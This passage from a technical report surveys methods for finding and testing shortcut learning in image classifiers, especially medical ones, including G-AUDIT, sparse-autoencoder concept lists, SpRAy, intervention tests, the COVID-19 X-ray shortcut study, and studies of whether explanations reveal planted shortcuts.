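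The team measured how much even a small utility, such as 0.05, could reduce a model's performance. They added an artificial mark to the images, linked it to the label with a chosen utility, and trained a model. They then tested the model on images where the mark always indicated the wrong label. At the utilities in the table, the AUC fell by up to about 0.2. This is roughly a worst case, since the mark was fully detectable and the correlation reversed completely.

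ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes how such a pattern arises in skin cancer images from two clinics. One treated mainly high-risk patients, and the other was a general practice with far fewer cancers. The clinics used different cameras, and one regularly placed rulers in its photographs to track lesion growth, so a model could learn to associate either the camera or the ruler with cancer. G-AUDIT can rank only recorded attributes, and rulers are not among the seven in the table. A high score for image size could still lead someone to compare the clinics' photographs and notice the rulers.

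The audit also works on text and tables. In 5,201 passages from medical records, labeled for language that stigmatizes patients, clinical specialty had higher utility than race or sex in two of three tasks. A model that relied on specialty could still treat groups differently, because all the obstetrics and gynecology patients were women and about 95% of the pediatric patients were Black. In records of 34,386 intensive-care patients, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as a missing temperature reading. Missing values may reflect how staff worked more than how ill the patient was.

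An earlier version, *Data AUDIT* (2023), used hundreds of trained models to confirm that the two scores pick out artifacts people can barely see. Someone who knows the task must still decide which high-scoring attributes are improper for a model to use. G-AUDIT also scores attributes one at a time, so it can miss a pair that predicts the label only in combination.

### Listing concepts with a sparse autoencoder

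Most image collections have no record of what is in the background. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to compile a list of concepts from the images themselves.

A network's activations are hard to read because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that represents the activations *z* using a few features from a long list. Its encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present, f(z) = ReLU(W_enc z), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activations from those features, ẑ = W_dec f(z). Training minimizes ‖z − ẑ‖² + λΣf(z), so the autoencoder must rebuild the activations accurately while keeping the total feature strength low.

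Suppose there are two activations, and the list contains features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the activations (0.6, 0.8) by using 0.6 of the first feature and 0.8 of the second, for a total strength of 1.4. Using only the third feature, at a strength of 1, gives the same result and incurs a smaller penalty. If images of beaches regularly produce these activations, the third feature will come to represent "beach". The list usually has 16 or 32 times as many features as there are activations, which leaves room for many specific concepts. Researchers also use sparse autoencoders on language models.

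Choi and Lim trained theirs on CLIP's activations for images from ImageNet, a public photograph collection. CLIP is an OpenAI network that matches images with text. To name a feature, software collects the images that activate it most, and GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, describes what they share. CLIP processes an image in patches, so the feature can also be located within the image.

ConceptScope then separates concepts that define a class from those that only accompany it. It measures how closely CLIP matches each image to the class name, first with the concept's region hidden and then with only that region visible. Suppose a sea turtle photograph has a match of 0.30 when whole, 0.15 without the shell and 0.27 with only the shell. The shell's score is the average of 0.30/0.15 and 0.27/0.30, or 1.45. If the match is 0.28 without the beach and 0.12 with only the beach, the beach scores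 0.74. ConceptScope averages each concept's scores over the class, then treats concepts with unusually high averages as part of the class and the rest as context.

The method counts a context concept as a bias if its average strength in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for all context concepts. In ImageNet, about 75% of leatherback sea turtle photographs show a beach and only 15% were taken underwater. The method also recovered the known link between birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds, a test dataset made by placing photographs of birds on land or water scenes.

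The bias rule compares concepts only within a class, so ConceptScope could flag blurred backgrounds in every class even if they were equally common in all of them and would not help a model tell the classes apart. Most of the thousands of concepts are also nearly absent from any one class, so a few will almost always exceed the threshold. CLIP's own shortcuts can distort the sorting too. If CLIP relies on beaches to recognize turtles, hiding the beach will lower the match sharply, and ConceptScope may classify the beach as part of the turtle.

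### Clustering heatmaps with SpRAy

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, looks for groups of similar heatmaps, which may correspond to different ways of reaching the same answer. It has four steps:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image in a class and reduce the heatmaps to the same size.
2. Build a similarity graph in which each heatmap is a point, with links to the heatmaps it most resembles. The weight wᵢⱼ is larger for more similar pairs.
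3. Put the weights in a matrix *W* and calculate the eigenvalues of L = D − W, where *D* lists each point's total link weight on its diagonal. (Software often uses a rescaled version.) A graph in *k* separate pieces has exactly *k* eigenvalues of zero, so a large gap after the first *k* eigenvalues suggests *k* clusters.
4. Inspect examples from each cluster to see what the model is using.

For example, two heatmaps might highlight a horse and two others a source tag. Each matching pair has a link of weight 1, and every other pair has a link of weight 0.1. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2. The gap between 0.4 and 2.2 indicates two clusters, without anyone having to specify "horse" or "tag" beforehand.

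When the researchers ran SpRAy on the older of the two PASCAL VOC classifiers, they found four clusters of explanations for "horse". One highlighted the horse and rider, and another the wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The remaining two highlighted the source tag, one in portrait images and the other in landscape images. The tag appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs. It probably formed two clusters because its position differed between portrait and landscape images, so the number of clusters can differ from the number of reasons behind the classifier's decisions.

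SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed sound when classifying horses. The network required square images, so rectangular ones had been padded at the edges. The planes in "aeroplane" photographs were surrounded by sky, so the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used this padding as evidence for a plane. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand. When they changed the padding method, the network's output changed substantially.

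This was a good demonstration in 2019 that clustering is useful, but SpRAy relies on differences between heatmaps. If a model used the tag in every horse photograph, there might be only one cluster. In a later comparison, SpRAy also failed to give usable labels on four of nine dataset versions.

### Probing a frozen model's mistakes

Errors can also reveal shortcuts. When a model mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird, the photograph still shows a waterbird, so the model probably erred because the water was missing. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to search for shortcuts. The method works on a frozen model, one whose internal numbers stay fixed, and requires correct class labels but no labels for the shortcut.

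For each class, the software crops patches from images the model assigned to that class and collects their activations in a matrix *A*. It then finds concept vectors *W* and amounts *U*, both without negative values, such that A ≈ UWᵀ. This represents each patch as a sum of concepts, such as "wing" and "open water". Vitry and colleagues used ten concepts per class in the tests with photographs.

The next step changes each misclassified image's activations in the direction that most reduces the error, a′ = a − d∇L(a), where *d* is the step size. If this tends to add a concept when the model has missed the class, and remove it when the model has wrongly reported the class, the model may be using the concept as a shortcut. The bias score is the average of the rates at which the concept is added in the first case and removed in the second. For example, if "open water" is added in 28 of 40 missed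 waterbirds and removed in 12 of 20 landbirds mistaken for waterbirds, the score is (0.7 + 0.6)/2 = 0.65. Vitry and colleagues flagged scores above 0.55.

In the Waterbirds dataset, the background matched the bird in 95% of training images, and the patches that most strongly activated the flagged concepts were mainly background. Suppressing these concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, while suppressing the same number of random concepts lowered it to 43.7%. This is good evidence that the model used the flagged concepts. Much of the problem remained, since methods that retrain the model using shortcut labels reach 86.7% to 92.9%, though with a larger network.

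The results were less clear on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which gender was the shortcut for "blond". Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. Random suppression gave 45.4%, but this varied so much between runs (±17.9 points) that the comparison is weak. The flagged concepts showed hair length, lips or eye makeup, and none corresponded closely to gender, because gender is spread across a face and the method examines small patches.

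Vitry and colleagues also used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit usually has its own color. Suppressing the flagged concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the images used for the search. The concepts did match the colors, so removing color probably also removed information about shape.

In the digit tests, the model had learned to associate gray with nine, but the search did not flag gray in any of its ten runs, perhaps because the model treated gray as the default. When the training data had no link between color and digit, the search still flagged an average of 1.4 to 2.1 concepts per model, out of at most 80. The method also needs enough errors to analyze, and a very accurate model may make too few unless the developer tests it on harder or different images.

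### Comparing search results with SPELUNKA

Some systems have no classes and no clear errors. A vision-language model, for example, scores how well an image matches a text, and a photo search might use these scores to rank pictures for the query "person". *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks for unexpected patterns in such rankings.

SPELUNKA uses one model to caption every image and another to extract objects and descriptions from the captions, then merges terms with the same meaning, such as "TV" and "television". For each term *e*, it calculates Δ(e) = p_top(e) − p_all(e), the term's frequency among the top-ranked images minus its frequency in the whole collection. It reports differences that remain clearly above or below zero when the images are resampled 1,000 times.

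When Apple's AIMv2 model ranked images in FairFace, a collection of faces, for the query "person", images captioned "Asian woman" were 18.7 percentage points more common among the top results than in the whole collection. "Asian man" was overrepresented by 16.9 points and "smiling" by 12.3. Parent and colleagues repeated the query on a second collection of faces, and 14 of 15 associations across several models had the same direction. This suggests that most of the associations come from the models rather than from one set of photographs.

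The captioning model may have biases of its own. Parent and colleagues show that the expected difference is (α − β) times the true one, where α is the chance of mentioning a term that applies and β is the chance of mentioning one that does not. If α is 0.8 and β is 0.1, a true difference of 20 points appears as 14. The expected difference has the correct direction whenever α is greater than β. But this assumes the error rates are the same for top-ranked images as for the rest. If half of all people smile, and the captioner mentions 90% of smiles in the top images but 70% overall, SPELUNKA will report a difference of 10 points where none exists.

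Parent and colleagues compared SPELUNKA with four other methods by testing how well each method's findings predicted which images would rank in the top 5%. Using 16 terms, SPELUNKA had an average AUC of 0.93 across the test queries. For "jewelry" its AUC was also 0.93, compared with 0.69 to 0.80 for the other methods, but with only two terms it was 0.56, lower than three of the other four. A high AUC means that the terms predict the ranking, but it doesn't establish that the associations are improper. For example, "necklace" could be an entirely reasonable predictor of a high rank for "jewelry". The check on Waterbirds provides even weaker evidence, because SPELUNKA extracted frequent words such as "water" and "trees", which shows that the captions mention the backgrounds but not that a model relies on them.

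### Shortcuts inherited from foundation models

Many developers now build image classifiers from a foundation model, a large general-purpose network often trained without task labels. They train a small classifier on its activations instead of training a whole network from scratch. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, warns that a shortcut in the foundation model can spread to every specialized model built on it.

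*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel et al., 2024) examined several of these models with BiLRP, a version of LRP that explains why a network treats two images as similar. BiLRP assigns relevance to pairs of regions, one from each image. A strong link between the hospital tags on two X-rays would suggest that the tags lead the network to treat the X-rays as similar. The developer does not need to specify a diagnosis or know which hospital supplied each image.

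The team used PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, to build a detector for COVID-19 in chest X-rays. All the positive images came from a collection on GitHub, while most negatives came from the NIH. Overall accuracy, with positive and negative cases weighted equally, was 88.6%. On the GitHub images alone, it was 75.2%, and the detector wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the negative cases, though that rate is uncertain because there were only 25 of them. The overall score hid this problem because the detector made no errors on the NIH images. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP represented positive X-rays as similar because of text printed on them.

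General-purpose models had similar faults. CLIP matched pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. When the researchers added the logo to every truck image, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, while the accuracy of classifiers built on SimCLR and Barlow Twins barely changed. Those two models instead responded more to people holding fish than to the fish. When the researchers kept only pictures with people and balanced the types of fish, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins.

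Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these faults more to the training method than to the data. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and text in an image often helps with that. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same picture, and a person in the center is a reliable cue for doing so. If this is right, auditing a developer's own dataset is not enough, because the foundation model may already respond too strongly to text or people before it processes that data.

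The same can happen in industrial inspection. A simple defect detector, which compared each product image with images of flawless products, relied partly on pixel-level noise. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.92. Switching to a better method of shrinking the images, which smoothed out this noise, lowered the score to 0.80 and raised the share of defects missed from 4% to 26%.

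### What people must do, and how to read an empty result

| Search | What someone must supply | What someone must judge |
|---|---|---|
| G-AUDIT | Labels and recorded attributes | Whether an attribute is proper evidence, and what it might stand for |
| ConceptScope | Images with class labels | Whether the concept belongs to the task and is also common in other classes |
| SpRAy | The model's internals and a set of images | What the heatmaps in a cluster have in common |
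| Gradient probes | The model's internals and labeled images, including enough errors | What the patches show, such as hair length standing in for gender |
| SPELUNKA | A query and a collection of images | Whether an association is reasonable or harmful |
| BiLRP | The model's internals and pairs of images | Whether the images should count as similar for that reason |

If a search finds nothing, the shortcut may be absent, too weak to detect, or of a kind the search cannot represent. A developer can narrow this down by planting a known shortcut. For instance, they could add an artificial tag to copies of the training images, vary how often it matches the label, train a model on each version and run the same search. If the search finds the tag whenever it matches the label in at least 80% of images, an empty result on the original data is good evidence that it contains no similar tags that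 match the label that often. A different kind of shortcut, such as scanner grain, would need a separate test.

Running several searches helps but can also raise false alarms. *ShortKit-ML* (2026), a set of tools for medical images, compared 12 detectors on artificial data with shortcuts of known strength. Only five detected a weak shortcut, and at most eight detected even the strongest. Three raised alarms when there was no shortcut. If those three were among the five that detected the weak shortcut, only two detectors could distinguish a weak shortcut from no shortcut. Requiring at least seven detectors to agree eliminated the false alarms but would also have missed the weak shortcut.

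## Testing whether the model really uses a suspected shortcut

The searches in the previous section produce suspected shortcuts, such as the source tag that a cluster of heatmaps highlights on horse photographs. An intervention test checks whether the model really uses the suspected feature. The developer adds, removes or swaps the feature, leaves the rest of the input unchanged, and measures how the output changes. This usually requires only the model's outputs, so outside auditors can do it too.

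### The procedure

For a hospital tag on chest X-rays, the steps are:

1. Write down the feature, the class it should favor and the expected change, such as "a tag raises the score for 'ill'". A change in the other direction then counts against the suspicion.
2. Remove the tag from X-rays that have one.
3. Add the tag to X-rays that lack one.
4. If ill and healthy patients' X-rays have different styles of tag, swap them.
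5. Make a control edit of the same size on the same X-rays, such as replacing a random patch.
6. Compare accuracy on unedited X-rays with and without the tag, separately for ill and healthy patients.

Removing a feature can change a model's output by a different amount than adding it. In the earlier example where a lesion alone gave an output of 0.7, erasing the tag lowered the output by only 0.2, but adding it to a healthy patient's X-ray would raise the output by 0.6. A developer who only erased tags would underestimate how much the tag can affect the output.

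*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* tested how removing text affects networks that identify an X-ray's projection, the direction in which the beam crossed the chest. A network trained on ordinary X-rays became significantly less accurate when the researchers removed the text from the test images. Networks trained on images without text performed well, so the task did not require it.

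Retraining a network without a feature can show whether the task requires that feature, but not whether the original network used it. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) used 1,980 brain scans, half of them from patients with the disease. Software had removed everything around the brain (skull-stripping). Networks trained on these scans averaged 81.6% accuracy. When the team reduced the scans to pure black and white, which removes the texture of the tissue, newly trained networks still averaged 78.1% to 81.6%, so a network can do the task without texture. Heatmaps highlighted the brain contours that skull-stripping had introduced. Tinauer and colleagues call reliance on these contours a shortcut, though the brain's outline can also carry real evidence, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain.

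A suspected shortcut can also be tested without editing images, by comparing a model's performance on images with and without the suspected feature. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, with a tube called a chest drain, so a drain often means that someone has already made the diagnosis. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) tested small classifiers trained on the activations of several foundation models. Most recognized a small pneumothorax well when a drain was present, but none did better than guessing when there was no drain. The models were poor at outlining the pneumothorax in both groups, which suggests that the classifiers were recognizing the drain. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) also found that all but one of its models detected pneumothorax better on images with drains.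 But patients with drains may differ in other ways, so a gap between groups is weaker evidence than a change caused by an edit.

### The spurious score

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, defined a score for the adding step. The tester takes inputs that lack the feature and that the model does not assign to the suspected class *c*, then adds the feature to each. The spurious score is the share that the model now assigns to *c*:

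score = P(f(x with the feature) = c | f(x) ≠ c)

Suppose a model classifies 200 untagged X-rays as "healthy". After the developer adds a tag to each, the model classifies 164 of them as "ill", so the score is 164/200, or 0.82. If a blank patch of the same size changes only six answers, for a score of 0.03, the presence of a patch explains little of the tag's effect.

Adebayo and colleagues call a model "spurious" if its score is above 0.85, and "normal" if its score is below 0.1 for every class and every feature tested. They chose these thresholds to get clear-cut models for grading explanation methods, so a developer should not treat a score of 0.82 as a pass.

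The score also depends on the decision threshold. In the earlier example, the tag always adds 0.6 to the output. With a threshold of 0.5, adding the tag to the 500 untagged X-rays changes every answer to "ill", so the score is 1. If the hospital raises the threshold to 0.75, the 475 healthy patients' answers no longer change, because their outputs rise only from 0.1 to 0.7. The 25 ill patients' answers still change, as their outputs rise from 0.3 to 0.9. The score falls to 25/500, or 0.05, which counts as "normal", even though the model relies on the tag as much as before.

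Reporting the average change in the output avoids this problem. *Look at What Matters* (2026), a study of models that grade diabetic eye disease, reports both the share of images whose grade changed and the average change in the predicted probability of moderate or worse disease. The researchers added artificial markers to retinal photographs and linked them to severity in training. They then tested the models without markers, with markers that followed the training pattern, and with the pattern reversed. When the markers were inside the visible retina, reversing the pattern worsened the performance of every method they compared.

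A model with a high score may still use proper evidence. *Mask of Truth* describes a model that used both the heart and the patient's pacemaker to detect enlarged hearts.

### The COVID-19 X-ray study

In 2020, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington applied most of this procedure in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The networks they tested are now old, but researchers still use the method. Developers had published many COVID-19 detectors as training instructions rather than finished models, so the team trained its own versions, hundreds of them according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

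Like many of those developers, the team took negative cases from one source and positive cases from another. The NIH supplied 112,120 X-rays, all negative. The positive cases came from a GitHub collection of 408 X-rays, gathered from scientific papers and websites. Almost any difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis. A second dataset also took its positive and negative cases from separate collections, though it seemed safer because both sources were in the same region of Spain.

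DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on the other. They report that the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 in one direction and from 0.992 to 0.76 in the other. Since guessing gives 0.5, the networks lost 60% and 47% of their advantage over guessing. Simpler models showed the same drop. The drop also persisted when the team counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so different definitions of a positive case did not explain it.

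Heatmaps then suggested what the networks were using. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted laterality markers, the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. Others highlighted arrows, the image edges or the diaphragm.

The team also trained generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but they also added or removed markers and brightened or darkened the image borders. The COVID-19 detectors usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class. This confirmed that the changes included features the detectors used, but the test could not show which ones mattered because the networks changed several at once.

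To isolate single features, the team edited X-rays by hand. They swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, and compared the effect with that of swapping random patches of the same size, which they did 1,000 times. They also moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive X-rays. The table shows the detector's outputs converted to probabilities, and its last column is inferred from the paper's p-values.

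| Edit | Probability of COVID-19 before | After | Random edits with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative X-ray receives the positive one's marker | 0.0001% | 49.8% | 4 of 1,000 |
| Positive X-ray receives the negative one's marker | 99.995% | 98.8% | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative X-ray's shoulders moved to the top corners | 0.001% | 0.8% | 4 of 1,000 |

In the positive X-ray, the odds of COVID-19 fell from about 22,000 to 1 to 79 to 1, although the change in probability looks small. This drop is strong evidence that the detector used markers and shoulder position. However, none of the three edits moved the probability across 50%, so a spurious score with that threshold would not have counted them. Single examples also cannot show how often a marker matters.

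### Why a good external test does not clear a model

A test at another hospital can reveal a shortcut only if the link between the shortcut and the label is different there. Suppose men make up 60% of positive cases and 45% of negative cases at both hospitals. A model that used only the patient's sex would have the same AUC at both, 0.5 + (0.60 − 0.45)/2, or 0.575. The external test would give the same result as the original test even though the model had learned nothing about the disease.

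To test whether such shortcuts were available, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' sex and the X-ray's projection. The AUCs were between 0.949 and 0.999 on both the original and the other dataset. A COVID-19 detector could therefore recognize either feature in X-rays from a new hospital. This does not prove that the detectors did so, or that the features predicted the disease in the same way in both datasets.

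The link between X-ray projection and COVID-19 ran in opposite directions in the two datasets. Front-to-back X-rays made up 26% of the GitHub collection and 40% of the NIH's, but 58.1% of the positive Spanish collection and 4.7% of the negative one, so a detector that had learned the link in one dataset would have been misled in the other. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets, so it may have raised the external scores. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining external performance came from shortcuts.

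The choice of external hospital also matters. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*, trained ten kinds of model on X-rays from 25 UK hospital centers. The models performed about as well as radiologists on UK patients, including those at a separate hospital trust in Leeds, but poorly on 852 X-rays from Granada in Spain. Testing only in Leeds would have missed this drop. However, the Spanish images were already cropped and came from one type of scanner, so the drop alone does not show that the models used a shortcut.

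A better external test includes cases that break the suspected link, such as healthy patients with a tag and ill patients without one. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that every hospital should contribute both positive and negative cases. Developers can then compare ill and healthy patients within the same hospital, where differences between hospitals cannot help the model tell them apart.

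### When the edit itself changes the answer

An edited image may look unlike anything in the training data, and the model may react to that instead of to the missing feature. Researchers call this missingness bias. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a network that correctly found a tumor in a brain scan. When they blacked out patches outside the tumor, the network's answer changed to "healthy". A developer who covered a tag with a black rectangle might see the same kind of change and wrongly conclude that the model had relied on the tag.

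*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that removing random or unimportant regions could change a model's answers. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), blacking out random small squares reduced accuracy faster than removing the most important regions first. Gray masks did less damage than black ones. The shape of a mask can also reveal what it hides, so a model may still detect the presence of a tag from a mask cut exactly around it.

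The control edit is the main protection against this error. If random patches change the output as much as the tag does, the test has not shown that the tag matters. But the control must resemble the real edit. A laterality marker is a bright letter, while a random patch of an X-ray is mostly gray tissue. A stricter control for the COVID-19 study would replace the negative X-ray's marker with one from another negative X-ray, which would keep a bright letter in the same place without changing the source's style.

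Sridhar and colleagues instead correct the outputs. They fit a formula, R(z) = Wz + b, where *z* is the model's list of class scores, so that the model's answers on masked images match its answers on the originals. This takes little computation and no retraining. But if the mask covers the shortcut, the original answer may be the wrong one, and a correction that favors it could hide part of the real effect.

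Editing can also remove evidence the model should use. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* that an artifact may overlap the part of the image that matters. If a ruler lies across a mole, for example, erasing the ruler also erases part of the mole.

### Realistic edits in 2026

Image generators can make edits that look natural. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used one to add signs of a chosen disease to real chest X-rays. They suspected that models trained to detect many diseases use one disease as a shortcut for another, because sicker patients tend to have several.

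Two radiology readers first checked 800 edited images without knowing which disease the team had requested, and judged 93% of them realistic. The team dropped emphysema and lung nodules from later tests, partly because the generator had added them in only 76% and 70% of cases, respectively. The team then added each remaining disease to X-rays with no findings and compared the models' outputs before and after.

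Adding one disease raised the predictions for others in every existing model tested. Even in Ark+, the model least affected, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for all the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points. Heatmaps for another model supported the suspicion by highlighting the added disease instead of the area where the predicted one would normally appear. But a percentile measures only rank among other predictions, so a large rise does not necessarily change the diagnosis.

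Some edits affected more than one disease. When Cooke and colleagues requested fluid in the lungs, the readers also saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images, compared with 35% to 50% for the other diseases. A model that reported an enlarged heart in those images may have been correct. The evidence is stronger for pairs where the edit did not also add the second disease, such as a higher score for hernia after the team added fluid. Running the generator on the same X-rays without requesting any disease would show how much of the change comes from the editing itself.

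## How often explanations miss a bias or raise a false alarm

Researchers can check an explanation against an intervention test that has established whether the model uses a feature. The explanation misses a bias if it does not reveal a shortcut the model uses, and it raises a false alarm if it points to a shortcut the model does not use. The rates of both errors depend on the shortcut, the explanation method and whether the reader knows what to look for. In the main experiments, heatmaps usually marked a visible shortcut that the model used, but they often marked the same feature when the model did not use it. They did poorly on blurred backgrounds.

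### Models with planted shortcuts

Adebayo and colleagues, who defined the spurious score, deliberately trained faulty models to evaluate explanations of them. The models sorted hand X-rays into five stages of bone development, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or recognized ten breeds of dog. In each faulty model's training data, images of one class had a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, or a blurred background that the model could use as a shortcut. The team also trained normal models that did not use any of these shortcuts.

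The team compared heatmaps using a standard index of visual similarity, on which identical images score 1. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for hand X-rays. An "ideal" heatmap here marks only the shortcut.

| Heatmaps compared | Better if | Tag, three gradient methods | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, three gradient methods | Blur, guided backpropagation |
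|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut: faulty model's heatmap and the ideal one | High | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Unknown shortcut: faulty and sound models, X-rays without the shortcut | Low | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm: faulty and sound models, X-rays with the shortcut | Low | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

The three gradient methods are the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network.

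All four methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it. But the sound models' heatmaps still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal heatmap for a faulty model. For dog photographs, the plain gradient's heatmaps were closer to that ideal for sound models (0.76) than for faulty ones (0.71). Someone who saw the tag highlighted therefore could not tell whether the model was faulty. When the shortcut was blur, the faulty models' heatmaps barely resembled the ideal, so the methods missed the shortcut even when the team knew where to look.

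The results for unknown shortcuts are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of untagged X-rays would not alert anyone to the tag. But on their scale, a score of 0.35 to 0.39 means the faulty and sound models' heatmaps looked quite different. Two sound networks trained separately might differ just as much, and an engineer with only one model has nothing to compare it with. Their conclusion is plausible for that engineer, but it does not follow from the score.

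Concept vectors revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes when the team tested for those concepts. They raised fewer false alarms but worked poorly for blur. When the team tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores for faulty and sound models did not differ significantly. Software that cuts images into segments and treats each segment as a possible concept did not solve this problem, since it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples tested.

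Rankings of influential training examples worked similarly. For a tagged X-ray, the faulty model's top-ranked examples included more tagged X-rays, but someone had to choose a tagged X-ray first to see this. The faulty model's top examples also came from the correct class more often than a sound model's did. Researchers treat matching classes as a sign of a good explanation, so this result could give a developer false confidence in a faulty model.

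### What people concluded from the explanations

In the same study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious signals. Participants saw the classifier's predictions either alone or with one kind of explanation. The table shows their median ratings.

| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
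|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept vectors | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, and the differences were statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, not a rejection of the model. People who saw influential examples also gave the sound model a 3, which suggests general caution more than detection of a fault. Only people who had both a warning and concept vectors rated the faulty model 2.

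These measurements are coarse. Among people who had a warning but no explanation, the faulty model received a higher median rating than the sound one. About half of the participants had little or no familiarity with machine learning, and all participants judged the same kind of classifier. The study is good evidence that showing people explanations does not reliably lead them to reject a faulty model, but it does not measure how well an experienced auditor would do if a rating of 3 led to an intervention test.

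In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) got a more favorable result by asking people to predict a model's answers instead of rating the model. They used a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background. In each of three sessions, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without explanations. By the last session, people who had studied without heatmaps were right 62.9% of the time, compared with 84.1% for those who had seen heatmaps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a network's last convolutional layer. Heatmaps unrelated to the classifier did not help (61.4%).

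Half of the examples were classifier mistakes, which made the rule easier to find because a husky on snow misclassified as a wolf is a strong hint. Snow is also easy to see and name. When Colin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes, none of the six heatmap methods helped. They suggest that knowing where to look was not enough, because the highlighted parts of the two species look very similar.

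### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to Adebayo and colleagues by asking whether explanations contain evidence of a shortcut that people overlook. For each shortcut, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks to recognize simple shapes. They trained a classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to predict whether an explanation came from a faulty network, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, where guessing gives 50%.

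| Explanation | Accuracy on dSprites (flat shapes) | Accuracy on 3dshapes (objects in a room) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients heatmaps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training examples | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

The ranges cover three shortcuts: a small square in the corner, a stripe, and faint noise over the whole image. On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate with heatmaps even when the image lacked the shortcut and belonged to a class unconnected with it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps from which a person could tell that the network was faulty.

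They also found a weakness in the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used. In a test with artificial explanations, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-shortcut measure, where a perfect heatmap scored 1. The classifier's accuracy on the noise was 51%, which correctly shows that the heatmaps contained no useful information.

The reply by Cardozo and colleagues shows that the information exists, but not that a developer could extract it. They trained a separate classifier for each shortcut on 70 networks that shared it, and building those networks required knowing the shortcut in advance. All their images were simple computer-generated shapes. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes finding spurious correlations as still a significant challenge. According to its review of earlier work, sparse autoencoders, a newer method, show promise when the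 shortcut is simple but often fail on data unlike the training set.

### Heatmaps that mark a watermark whether or not it matters

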